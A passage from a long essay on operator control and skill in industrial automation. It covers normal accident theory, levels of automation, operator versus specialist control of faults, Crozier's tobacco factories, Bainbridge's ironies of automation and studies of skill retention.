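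Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may call off a landing but can't order one to go ahead. Calling it off sends the aircraft back into a nearly empty sky, so the decision is almost always safe and requires no knowledge of what is happening elsewhere. But a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Refinery operators usually face similar risks. Closing a valve to protect one unit may starve another of feed or raise the pressure upstream, so local authority does operators little good without information about the rest of the plant.

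A blow-out on the Norwegian platform Snorre A in 2004 is closer to the case that worried Perrow. According to SINTEF, the planners had not considered the operation on the well particularly complex. Then gas began to rise through the sea around the platform. The crew needed drilling mud to regain control of the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas. The pumps needed the main power supply, which the crew had shut down because it too could start a fire. Managers onshore handed the decisions to the platform manager. The crew improvised a plan that no procedure covered, kept their actions coordinated, and brought the well under control.

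SINTEF infers that a system can become more complex and more tightly coupled during an emergency, while Perrow treated complexity and coupling as fairly stable. The crew also combined central and local control, at least during the crisis. One success can't show that this combination saved the platform, and a good record can hide problems. Scott Sagan found that American nuclear forces had several serious incidents during the Cuban missile crisis, despite their excellent public record. Strict discipline had sometimes encouraged people to cover up safety problems.

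### Testing Perrow's second scheme

Perrow placed whole industries on his chart by judgement. He admitted that he might have inferred some positions from how often the industries had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues object that designs vary within an industry and that the chart fits the accident records poorly. Commercial aircraft, for instance, are in the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems but rarely crash. They also object that manufacturing is in the safest corner even though refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. That objection is partly unfair, because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

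Leveson and colleagues make a stronger objection about bakeries, which Perrow considered safe because their interactions are linear. They argue that even a bakery with complex interactions would be safe from large explosions, because it doesn't store enough energy to cause one. Complexity and coupling therefore don't determine how much harm an accident can do, though they may affect how likely it is.

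The theory is also hard to test. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes that critics find its definitions imprecise and say it lacks criteria for quantifying complexity. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record can rule out a future normal accident. Researchers can still compare accident rates in plants of the same kind. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, did this for 70 American refineries over five years, treating available resources as a factor associated with coupling, and found that resources were related to reliability (p = 0.01). *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, also based on 70 refineries in the same years, found a similar relationship between resources and accidental releases of hazardous substances after controlling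 for complexity and coupling. Both results suggest that resources matter even among plants in one industry, but they don't show that accidents are inevitable.

### Process plants and packaging lines

Müller and Oehm avoided some of these difficulties by asking what operators face. They compared the process industries, such as petrochemicals and power generation, with discrete processing, in which machines form, fill and wrap separate items such as biscuits or cups of yoghurt.

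In a process plant, many variables affect each other at once. The temperature of a liquid leaving a heat exchanger depends on the steam valve, the steam pressure, the liquid's flow and its heat capacity, among other things. Interactions on a packaging line are fewer and easier to trace. If yoghurt splashes onto the rim of a cup, the seal that the next machine applies will leak, and an operator who looks back along the line can find the splash. The harder problems come from the materials and surroundings, and factories don't measure many of these influences. Damp paperboard, for example, is easier to shape but weaker.

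Feedback is quick on a packaging line. When an operator changes the feed rate of a bread slicer, the next slice has a different thickness. Packaging operators can also stop the line, clear it and start again, usually losing a few items. Process operators seldom get such quick feedback or can restart so easily. The same conditions act on all the fluid in the process, so one mistake can spoil all of it.

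Packaging operators can see most faults directly, such as a squashed chocolate, but they need a test to find a leaking seal. Control-room operators depend on instruments and tend to have too much information, while packaging operators tend to have too little.

Packaging and process operators deal with faults differently. In one study of dairy packaging that Müller and Oehm cite, faults occurred every 4.5 minutes on average early in the machines' life, or about 107 times in an eight-hour shift. At a juice bottling plant with machines in a later phase, the average interval was 748 minutes. Packaging operators clear most faults in under two minutes, often by removing the symptom but not the cause. Process operators spend more of their effort on prevention. They can rely less on having seen a serious fault before because, according to Chemical Processing's *Operator Training* (2026), complex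 systems rarely fail the same way twice.

When operators recognise nearly all of the hundred stoppages in a shift, few of those stoppages count as exceptions in Perrow's 1967 scheme. A refinery may have far fewer faults but more exceptions, because more of its faults are new to its operators.

Müller and Oehm could draw on a large research literature about process plants, but their description of packaging relies heavily on informal observation and conversations with experts, and they call it somewhat speculative. They also do not claim that the machines alone determine operators' jobs. Factories may give packaging operators simple tasks partly because mistakes there have minor consequences.

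### Predictable output and unforeseen accidents

Woodward considered process production the most predictable kind of production, but Perrow placed chemical plants, which use process production, among the systems most prone to unforeseen accidents. The two judged plants over different periods, which explains much of the contradiction.

Frequent small faults average out, so a manager can plan for them. If a packaging line has 107 independent stoppages in an average shift, about two-thirds of its shifts will have between 97 and 117. Serious accidents are too rare to average out over any period that matters for planning. Suppose a process plant has one every 10,000 shifts, or about every nine years. A researcher who spent a full week in each of 25 such plants would cover 525 shifts and have only a 5 per cent chance of being there for an accident. Woodward's team spent a week at most in any firm,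 so it could learn how well process firms met their targets but almost nothing about accidents this rare.

Leveson and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety. A reliable plant does what its specification requires, and a safe one causes no unacceptable losses. A plant that produces chemicals on schedule while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. Woodward's predictability is close to reliability, while Perrow was concerned with safety.

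Equipment that keeps a plant's output steady can also produce puzzling accidents. Heat recovery and continuous flow make production cheaper, but they also connect parts of the plant that would otherwise fail separately. Automatic controllers keep the output steady, but SINTEF notes that they can hide the conditions behind an abnormal state. For example, a level controller can hide a leak from an operator who watches only the level. People may therefore not understand a plant well even when it runs steadily. However, steady operation does not always make a system more complex. Perrow observes that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine, and that most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become less so.

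Operators and controllers also produce some of the predictability. Müller and Oehm report that it is hard for even continuous plants to meet the same specification every time, so operators compensate by changing settings and proportions. Anyone who looks only at the finished product may conclude that the process hardly needs these corrections.

Whether the rare accidents are really unforeseeable is still disputed. Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) recounts that, after the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, investigators learned that the company had carried out formal hazard studies for only some risks. An accident can surprise everyone in the control room even if a more thorough study would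 have predicted it. The evidence supports a more modest claim than Perrow's, that process plants can fail in ways their operators do not recognise and that years of steady production give little warning of such failures.

### Three plants compared

The table below classifies a job shop that machines parts to order, a dairy's packaging line and an oil refinery under each scheme. For Perrow's 1967 types, ordinary running and serious faults have separate rows, following the advice of Scott and colleagues to classify tasks. Müller and Oehm did not study job shops, so the job shop's entries in the last four rows are inferences.

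| | Job shop | Packaging line | Refinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward's group | Unit and small batch | Large batch and mass | Process |
| Perrow 1967, ordinary running | Engineering | Routine | Routine |
| Perrow 1967, serious fault | Engineering | Craft | Nonroutine |
| Thompson's type | Intensive | Long-linked | Long-linked |
| Perrow 1984, interactions | Mostly linear | Mostly linear | Complex |
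| Perrow 1984, coupling | Loose | Loose, if there are buffers between machines | Tight |
| Control that suits it, on the 1984 scheme | Central or local | Central or local | Both at once |
| Delay before a correction shows | Short | Almost none | Often long |
| Can operators pause the process? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| What operators can see | The part itself | Most faults, but few measurements | Instrument readings, often too many |
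| Operators' main task | Setting up and adapting to each order | Clearing familiar faults and checking quality | Anticipating deviations and adjusting settings |

Some of these placements are debatable. A job shop's schedule can be complex even if its machinery is not, because jobs compete for the same machines. A packaging line is more tightly coupled if it has no buffers, because a stopped machine soon blocks the one before it. Work on a packaging line counts as craft work during a serious fault because operators often find the cause from experience when the manual does not help. For example, one operator stopped yoghurt trays from falling by wiping the conveyor belt with a wet sponge.

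Work at the refinery changes most between ordinary running and a serious fault. On most days, written procedures and central planning are adequate for the operators' work. During a serious fault, the same operators may need to investigate a problem nobody has seen before and act on their own judgement. A company that designs their jobs around ordinary days will give them little authority to do so.

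## Who is allowed to deal with deviations

When a part jams in an assembly machine, the machine may clear it automatically, the operator may open the guard and pull it out, or the operator may have to call a technician and wait. Which of these happens depends on choices the company makes. It can buy a machine that recovers from some jams, and it can train its operators to clear the rest or forbid them to reach inside the guard. The company therefore divides control over deviations between people and automation, and also between operators and specialists such as engineers and maintenance technicians.

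### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers have mostly studied the division between people and automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described it as a scale of ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank were writing about remotely controlled underwater machines, but engineers have since applied the scale to aircraft, cars and factories. The most common later wording of the levels is roughly as follows.

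| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
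| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without informing or consulting the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the valve stays where it is at level 5, but the computer moves it at level 6. Level 6 may be the better choice for an emergency shutdown if a needless stop costs little and a late one could kill someone. From level 7 upwards, the operator can only try to undo what the computer has done, which may work for a valve but not for a spoiled batch.

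The scale mainly describes decisions and actions, but much automation only gathers or interprets information. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table scores an invented machine that places components on circuit boards, using the ten levels for choosing an action and a rougher scale for the other three functions.

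| Function | Ordinary running | After a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: a camera locates every board and component | Medium: a sensor shows where the machine stopped |
| Analysing information | High: software calculates how far each part is out of line | Low: the screen shows an error code but no cause |
| Choosing an action | Level 8: software corrects the position and keeps a log | Level 1: a person works out what to do |
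| Carrying it out | High: motors move the part | None: a person removes it by hand |

This machine is highly automated in ordinary running, but most of the work is manual once it jams. Even a full set of scores doesn't show which person makes the decisions, because level 1 means only that a person decides. That person could be the operator at the machine or a technician in another building.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how a proposed degree of automation would affect people's workload, awareness and skill, then the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. By these criteria, designers have more reason to automate information gathering than risky decisions.

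Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to sharing out functions in this way. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", after the lists that engineers once used to decide who should do what.) They argued that automating one of a person's tasks also changes the others. A machinist who turns a handle can feel a blunt tool dragging against the metal. If a motor turns the handle instead, the machinist loses that information, although the designer meant to automate only the action. Someone also has to program the motor, watch it and notice when it is doing the wrong thing.

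Parasuraman and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking designers to examine the effects on people. But designers can't predict those effects by scoring each function separately, so the scores are more useful for describing a machine than for deciding what to automate next.

### Operator control and specialist control

Psychologists studying factory work in the 1980s examined who dealt with the faults that automation left. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, distinguished two designs for an operator's job. Under specialist control, which was more common, operators run and monitor the machine, and engineers or other specialists handle its problems. Under operator control, operators handle most of the problems themselves.

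Wall and colleagues followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as their jobs changed from specialist to operator control. The operators learned basic maintenance and how to correct faults. The study compared the same work before and after the change, which avoids a problem with comparing factories: a firm that trusts its operators may also have better machines or more experienced staff. But it does not separate the effects of authority from those of training, because the operators gained both.

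Downtime, the time a machine stands idle because of a fault, fell after the change. It fell most on high-variance machines, which had more problems for the operators to deal with. The operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt under less pressure.

The lower pressure is a little surprising, because the operators now had more to think about and more responsibility. In a theoretical paper from the same year, *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) distinguished an operator's control from the mental demands of the job, responsibility for production and contact with other people. They expected these to affect stress, satisfaction and performance differently. An operator who must meet a target but has to wait for a technician has responsibility without control. Letting that operator clear a jam may relieve more pressure than the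 extra duty adds.

Shorter waits for technicians could explain why the gain was larger on high-variance machines. Suppose a technician takes ten minutes to arrive. A machine that stops twelve times a shift loses two hours to waiting, while one that stops twice loses 20 minutes. If operators cleared the faults themselves, the company would save six times as much waiting time on the less reliable machine, even if the operators were no better than the technicians at diagnosis and never prevented a fault. The larger gain is therefore not necessarily a sign that operators were using their knowledge where it was most useful.

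### Fewer faults or shorter stoppages

Jackson and Wall reanalysed the same data in 1991 to test these two explanations. They looked separately at total downtime, the number of stoppages and their average length. If the benefit came from ending the wait for a technician, stoppages should have become shorter but no less frequent. If it came from operators using their knowledge to prevent faults, there should have been fewer stoppages. The invented figures below show why total downtime can't distinguish between these explanations.

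| Invented example | Stoppages per shift | Minutes per stoppage | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under specialist control | 10 | 12 | 120 minutes |
| Operators end the wait but prevent nothing | 10 | 6 | 60 minutes |
| Operators prevent half the faults but repair no faster | 5 | 12 | 60 minutes |

Jackson and Wall found that the number of stoppages fell. Quicker repairs alone could not explain this, because a technician's late arrival makes a stoppage longer but does not cause it. An operator who hears a parts feeder begin to rattle can adjust it before it jams, but this requires knowing what the rattle means as well as having permission to touch the feeder, so their result points to skill.

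The average length of a stoppage is harder to interpret. Suppose the 120 minutes in the table consist of eight short faults of five minutes each and two long ones of 40 minutes each. If operators prevent six of the short faults, downtime falls to 90 minutes, but the average stoppage lengthens from 12 minutes to 22.5. A manager who watched only the average would think the operators had got worse at repairs. The number of stoppages can also mislead if a factory records one only when somebody calls a technician, because faults will seem to disappear when operators clear small jams themselves. Anyone repeating the comparison should therefore take the count from the machine.

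A second study, *Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992), examined a robotics line where a new payment system had led operators to take on more of the fault management. It compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 after it. The line's running time improved progressively, at first because operators responded to faults more quickly and later because they prevented them.

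One would expect that order if operators needed time to learn how the line failed. Better pay could have made them hurry from the first day, but it could not have given them the knowledge to predict faults. Still, this was one line with no comparison group, and other things may have changed over 127 shifts. Together, the two studies are good evidence that operators prevented faults, but weaker evidence of how much a different factory could expect to benefit.

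### When discretion pays

If Ashby and Perrow were right, operators' discretion should help more in an uncertain process, where no written procedure can cover every disturbance. Cordery, Morrison and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance*, tested this over time with teams that ran wastewater treatment plants. These plants suit the question because they all do much the same job, but some receive a steadier flow than others. Heavy rain or a factory's discharge can change the amount of water and what is in it. Cordery and colleagues found that greater autonomy improved performance more where the teams' work was more uncertain.

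*Putting the team in the driver's seat* (Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2022), a broader meta-analysis, also linked autonomy to better team performance, both through how members handled the task and through how they got on with each other. Routine work weakened the link through the task but not the one through relationships, so a team with a predictable job may still gain something from autonomy, though less. Autonomy's influence did not vary with how much members depended on one another for their work. However, a score for average routineness can mislead, because a refinery crew's work is routine on most days but not during a serious fault.

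Some advocates of lean production have argued that factories should eliminate craft workers' discretion altogether, and a simple calculation supports them. If a product requires 1,000 assembly tasks and workers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each, only about 37 per cent of products will be free of mistakes (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If a fixed method reduced the chance of error to one in ten thousand, the figure would rise to about 90 per cent.

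This is a strong argument for standardising a step that somebody has already worked out, but it applies much less to faults that no procedure covers. A company can require its workers to tighten every bolt in the same way and still let them stop the line, look for the cause of a bad batch and change a setting. The studies of operator control mainly examined discretion over faults.

### The pigment plant

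Wall and colleagues studied stand-alone machines. In a continuous plant, the computer controls more of the process and a mistake can spread further, so managers may hope to rely less on operators. Buchanan and Bessant (1985), in *Failure, Uncertainty and Control*, studied a computer-controlled pigment plant in Scotland where managers had expected to do so. The research began with two years of participant observation at the plant. Three years later, the researchers interviewed production managers and operators and watched the plant for one full shift.

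Good production with the new systems depended more on the presence and ability of operators than it did in simpler batch production, though managers had expected the systems to reduce human intervention and control. Buchanan and Bessant attributed this dependence on operators to the limitations of the computer controls and the expense of errors. Operators needed considerable skill, knowledge and experience to deal with process faults and unexpected events.

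Plants needed operators because controllers could not handle some deviations and mistakes were expensive. Managers could have accepted the losses if mistakes had been cheap, and operators would have had little to do if the controllers had handled everything. Engineers have since removed many of the limitations that control computers had in 1985, but errors in a large integrated plant are no cheaper, so an operator who corrects fewer deviations may still be just as necessary.

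The operators did not control everything and still depended on managers and engineers with technical and chemical expertise for serious problems. They had to stay near the controls, isolated from the rest of the plant, which limits what a person can learn about the process first-hand. They also had some messy manual jobs that the computers did not do. The operators of the new system found the work interesting and challenging, but other operators were less enthusiastic.

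At the pigment plant, operators therefore dealt with many faults, and specialists dealt with the worst ones. This division is sensible if operators can recognise a serious problem early and specialists, who are less likely to be available at night, can be reached when it happens.

### Why specialist control persists

Companies were slow to adopt operator control, even if it reduces downtime. A survey of 564 British manufacturers, which Wall, Wood and Leach discuss in Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), gives a rough idea of the pace. In the late 1990s, 72 per cent of the firms had given employees more say over their work to at least some degree, but only 23 per cent had done so extensively. Four years later, the proportion doing so extensively had nearly doubled. These figures cover many kinds of delegation, not just permission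 to repair machines.

There are good reasons to keep some repairs for specialists. Suppose a fault occurs once every five years on each of 50 machines. The operator of one machine will rarely see it, while a technician who looks after all 50 will see it about ten times a year. Repairs can also be dangerous, and training every operator to do them costs money.

But companies did not always base their choice on such reasons. Burnes (1988), in *New technology and job design*, studied nine engineering firms over three years as they introduced and used computer-controlled machine tools. He rejected the view that technology determined the operators' jobs, and instead emphasised managers' values and competence and each firm's existing structures and practices. A manager who doesn't trust machinists with programming will give it to someone else, and may never find out whether the machinists could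 have done it well.

High risk and strict regulation also seem to leave room for more than one workable arrangement. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, Bourrier (1996) found that the two plants used quite different strategies to pursue reliability and effectiveness. She used strategic analysis, a method of studying what each group in an organisation stands to gain or lose. The method came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, whose best-known case concerns factories where specialists had an interest in keeping operators away from the machinery.

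### Breakdowns in the tobacco factories

In the 1950s and 1960s, a French state monopoly made cigarettes in 14 factories under a head office in Paris. *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* (Kuty, 1997) retells Crozier's study of them in detail. A workshop had 60 to 120 production workers, about four-fifths of them women, who operated the machines, and about a dozen maintenance workers, who repaired them. Supervisors were formally in charge of the production workers, but rules from Paris left them few decisions to make. For example, seniority determined who worked on which machine, and when someone was absent, the supervisor had to ask for volunteers in order of seniority.

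No rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long a repair should take. Only maintenance workers were allowed to do repairs. Some supervisors might have been able to make simple adjustments, but the maintenance workers used the regulations to stop them. They also hid the machines' plans and taught one another their methods on the job. Production workers could not be promoted into their group, because the monopoly recruited for each group separately.

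Production workers lost part of their wages if their output fell below 85 per cent of the norm, even when a breakdown caused the shortfall. Suppose a worker would exactly meet the norm in an eight-hour shift without stoppages. If output depends only on running time, 72 minutes of stoppage would bring her down to 85 per cent, and any further delay would cost her money. A maintenance worker who worked slowly could therefore reduce her pay, and her supervisor could do little about it.

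The interviews were consistent with this. Production workers got on fairly well with their supervisors but did not consider them very important. Three-quarters said they had a good relationship with the maintenance worker responsible for their own machine, but fewer were as positive about maintenance workers in general. Kuty interprets this gap as a sign of hostility that the workers found hard to admit. Relations between supervisors and maintenance workers were openly bad. About half the maintenance workers criticized the supervisors very harshly, and some saw no use for them in the factory. A third of the supervisors would not answer a question about the maintenance workers' competence.

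Crozier argued that the maintenance workers had power because there was little else to bargain over. When rules make nearly everything predictable, the people who control a remaining source of uncertainty have power over everyone it affects. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he put this as a paradox, writing that such power "increases in direct ratio to its rarity". More rules would have weakened the maintenance workers only if those rules covered repairs. Rules about anything else could even have made them stronger by leaving other people less room to bargain.

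Crozier and Friedberg later made this a general principle in *Actors and Systems* (1980). Those who control most of the crucial uncertainties have an advantage over others, though the way an organisation works limits what they can gain from it. They also pointed out that people can create uncertainty, for instance through how they distribute authority and information. The tobacco workers did this by hiding the plans, which prevented anyone else from judging how long a repair should take, though it did not make the machines break down more often.

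Uncertainty was probably not the only source of the maintenance workers' power. They also led the union, and they were men in workshops staffed mostly by women. One case isn't enough to separate these influences. The monopoly's rules on seniority and recruitment were also unusually rigid, whereas a private firm could have brought in an outside mechanic or rewarded a supervisor who learned to do repairs. Crozier's argument is most convincing where nobody can replace the people who understand the fault.

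Automation can produce the same situation without hidden plans. As automatic controllers take over the common deviations, the ones left are rarer, and fewer people know how to correct them. If Crozier was right, whoever can correct them becomes harder to overrule. That may be the operators, as it partly was in the pigment plant, or a maintenance department, or the firm that supplied the control system. The production workers in the tobacco factories were beside their machines all day and saw them break down, but they had no plans to study and were not allowed to try a repair.

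## How operator skill is formed and lost

People learn little about repairing a machine from watching it break down unless they can try a remedy and see whether it works. Automation removes many of these chances because it does the ordinary work through which operators used to learn. How much this matters depends on what operators' skill consists of, how quickly it fades, and whether they still need it.

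### What a skilled operator knows

An operator standing beside a pump can hear that it is running roughly. In the control room, the same operator can infer the trouble from unsteady pressure and falling flow. If the pump does something nobody on the shift has seen before, the operator has to think of a possible cause, work out what else would be true if that were the cause, and check. This diagnosis requires physical familiarity, instrument readings, and some understanding of why the process behaves as it does.

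Morgan (2026), in *Smarter Ships*, describes the physical part of operator skill from his years as a marine engineer. Junior engineers standing watch in the engine room learned to notice a change in a pump's vibration, the smell of overheating insulation or a slightly different exhaust note. Shipping companies later left engine rooms unstaffed for long periods and relied on alarms. Morgan believes engineers lost their early sense of trouble as a result. This is one engineer's recollection. A good sensor can detect vibrations that no hand could feel, but an alarm covers only what its designers chose to measure.

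Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, studied the same change in pulp and paper mills for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Before the mills installed computer control, operators worked beside the equipment and judged the pulp by its look, smell and feel. Zuboff called this action-centred skill, which people learned by doing the job and often could not put into words. Once the computers were installed, operators sat in a control room and read numbers about the pulp on a screen. Some at first distrusted the numbers and went out to look. The new work required what Zuboff called intellective skill. Operators had to know what each number stood for, picture the process behind it and reason from one reading to the next.

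Zuboff thought managers could use the same computers either to automate, so that people did less, or to "informate", giving people new information about the process. At one mill, operators who received current figures on energy and chemical costs found ways to save money. Some managers were uneasy because knowing the costs had been part of their authority.

Zuboff's interviews are good evidence of how the work changed, but she did not measure how well operators performed before and after. Many of the people she met had learned their trade on the old equipment. Her study therefore doesn't show whether someone who has never handled pulp can learn to read the screen equally well.

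### Does automation lower skill?

In 1958, after studying 13 highly mechanised factories, James Bright of Harvard Business School ranked machinery on 17 levels of mechanisation, which fall into four groups.

| Levels | What the machinery does |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nothing at first (bare hands), then hand tools, powered hand tools and power tools that a person guides |
| 5–8 | Follows a fixed cycle or program, at the higher levels by remote control or when material arrives |
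| 9–11 | Measures the work, signals errors and records performance |
| 12–17 | Changes its own action in response to measurements, and at the top anticipates what the work will need |

Bright found that the skill required of operators generally rose while people still guided the tool, then fell as machines took over guiding, measuring and correcting. At the highest levels of automation, the operator contributed little. Bright accepted that maintenance and set-up work could become more demanding, but thought managers exaggerated how much.

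Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who had trained as a coppersmith, used Bright's findings in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) to argue more broadly that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, because workers who only carry out instructions are cheaper and easier to control. Machines help managers do this by moving knowledge from the shop floor into equipment and engineering offices. Critics replied that workers resist, that managers have aims besides control, and that Braverman compared modern factory hands with an idealised craftsman. Other writers, including Blauner, expected automation to raise skill by removing the dullest tasks and leaving those that need judgement.

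Part of this dispute comes from averaging. Suppose a company employs 100 machinists, each with a skill of 5 on some scale. After it automates, it employs 80 machine minders at 4 and 20 programmers at 9. The average is still 5, although four-fifths of the jobs now need less skill. Braverman's supporters could point to the machine minders, while his opponents could point to the programmers. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence in the 1980s and found upgrading in some jobs and downgrading in others, with little clear change overall.

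Operator skill also depends on how a company designs the jobs. Burnes found in British engineering firms that the same machine tool can be run by a machinist who writes its programs or by one who only loads it. In *Linking Workforce Skill Level Decisions to the Adoption of Advanced Manufacturing Technologies*, Pagell (1997) collected data from production and personnel managers at about 30 installations of computer-controlled machinery. He found no evidence that success required highly skilled employees, and some very successful installations had very low-skilled operators. He suggested that matching skills to how much the products, the process and the market changed might help.

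A sample of 30 could miss a moderate benefit from skill, but it is large enough to disprove the claim that nobody can succeed without skilled operators. His finding is compatible with Jackson and Wall's conclusion that operators used their knowledge to prevent stoppages. A factory with stable products and a technician close by may do well with unskilled operators and still have more stoppages than it would with skilled ones.

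Bright and Pagell mostly described machinery that was working properly. Bright's curve shows how much skill operators contribute during normal operation, and an operator at level 17 contributes very little until the machine does something wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Researchers have tested some premises of her argument much more thoroughly than others.

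She began with designers, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. Designers still leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The pigment plant in Scotland fits this pattern because it still needed operators to handle faults, but a few case studies can't show how common the pattern is.

The remaining tasks are to monitor the automation and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. Bainbridge's next premise, which experimenters have tested more than any other, was that manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only monitored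 for years may have become inexperienced again, and an inexperienced operator has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

Operators can also lose their knowledge of the process if they rarely use it. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Theory taught in a classroom doesn't last without practice. Experiments support the claim about retrieval, but there is less evidence on whether practice is the only way to acquire the knowledge.

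Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has no such preparation. Experiments on vigilance and takeover have tested this premise and the related premise that people are poor at watching for rare events.

Bainbridge observed that operators usually take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than average just when they have had the least practice. She inferred that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. This does not hold for every plant. If a plant can shut itself down simply and cheaply, its operators need not be able to rescue it, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown in such cases. Her argument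 is strongest for systems that operators must stabilize before they can stop them, such as an aircraft in flight.

Bainbridge also feared that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. This is the hardest premise to test, because researchers would have to compare generations who also differ in schooling, equipment and training. The best evidence comes from short experiments in other kinds of work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes one in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The result is what Bainbridge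 would have predicted, though one task and one quiz can't show what happens over a career.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### Forgetting how to start a plant

Starting up a chemical plant is a good test of skill retention because operators do it rarely and have to get it right. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained engineering students to start a simulated waste-water plant. In the simplest version, students had to set valves, heaters and tanks in 13 steps within three minutes. Their performance was measured by how much purified gas they produced. Training took two hours, and the results included only students who reached a minimum output. Two weeks later, they repeated the task without help. Some had taken a half-hour refresher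 in between, practising the start-up four times with the manual.

Frank and Kluge ran three studies of 80 students each. In one, the steps had a fixed order. In another, the last steps depended on the temperature readings, and in the third, the students had to carry out two procedures at once.

| Procedure | No refresher, litres | Practice refresher, litres |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 337, falling to 83 | 329, falling to 207 |
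| Steps that depend on readings | 396, falling to 19 | 378, falling to 106 |
| Two procedures at once | 490, falling to 44 | 435, falling to 294 |

These figures exaggerate how much the students forgot. They compare each student's best attempt at the end of training with the first attempt two weeks later, so output would probably have fallen somewhat even if the students had remembered everything. The plant also produces no gas until the last steps, so one slip can reduce output to nothing. The number of mistakes is a fairer measure. In the fixed-order study, students without a refresher made 11 per cent of the possible mistakes after training and 53 per cent two weeks later. For those who had practised, the figure rose only from 20 to 26 per cent.

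Comparing refreshed with unrefreshed students avoids the problem with the starting value, which affects both groups. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, repeated the fixed-order task with 76 students. On the first attempt after two weeks, the two groups without a refresher averaged 127 and 150 litres, and the two with one averaged 257 and 276. By the third attempt the difference was no longer significant. This fits the theory that people keep the memory of what they have learned but lose access to it, and regain access with use. That may be too late for an operator whose first attempt is on a real plant.

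Just before the test, Kluge and colleagues also had half the students do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unsmiling assessors. The stress did not significantly affect the start-up, but it made students more likely to neglect a second task, reporting the level in a tank every 50 seconds. An operator under pressure might carry out the emergency procedure correctly but miss what was happening elsewhere in the plant.

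The refresher improved what students did but not their scores on a written test about the plant. A company that checks its operators' competence with a written test could therefore miss a large loss of skill.

All these participants were students with two hours' training. Operators with years of practice should forget more slowly, so the size of the loss in these experiments is a poor estimate of the loss in a real control room. A case from accounting suggests that long experience does not fully prevent forgetting. According to Scientific American, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. After losing the system, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

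### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are closer to plant operators, since they have years of training and spend much of each flight supervising automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

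Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) found a clearer loss of manual skill when they asked 126 pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, who make far more landings. Recent practice mattered more than how long ago the pilots had trained.

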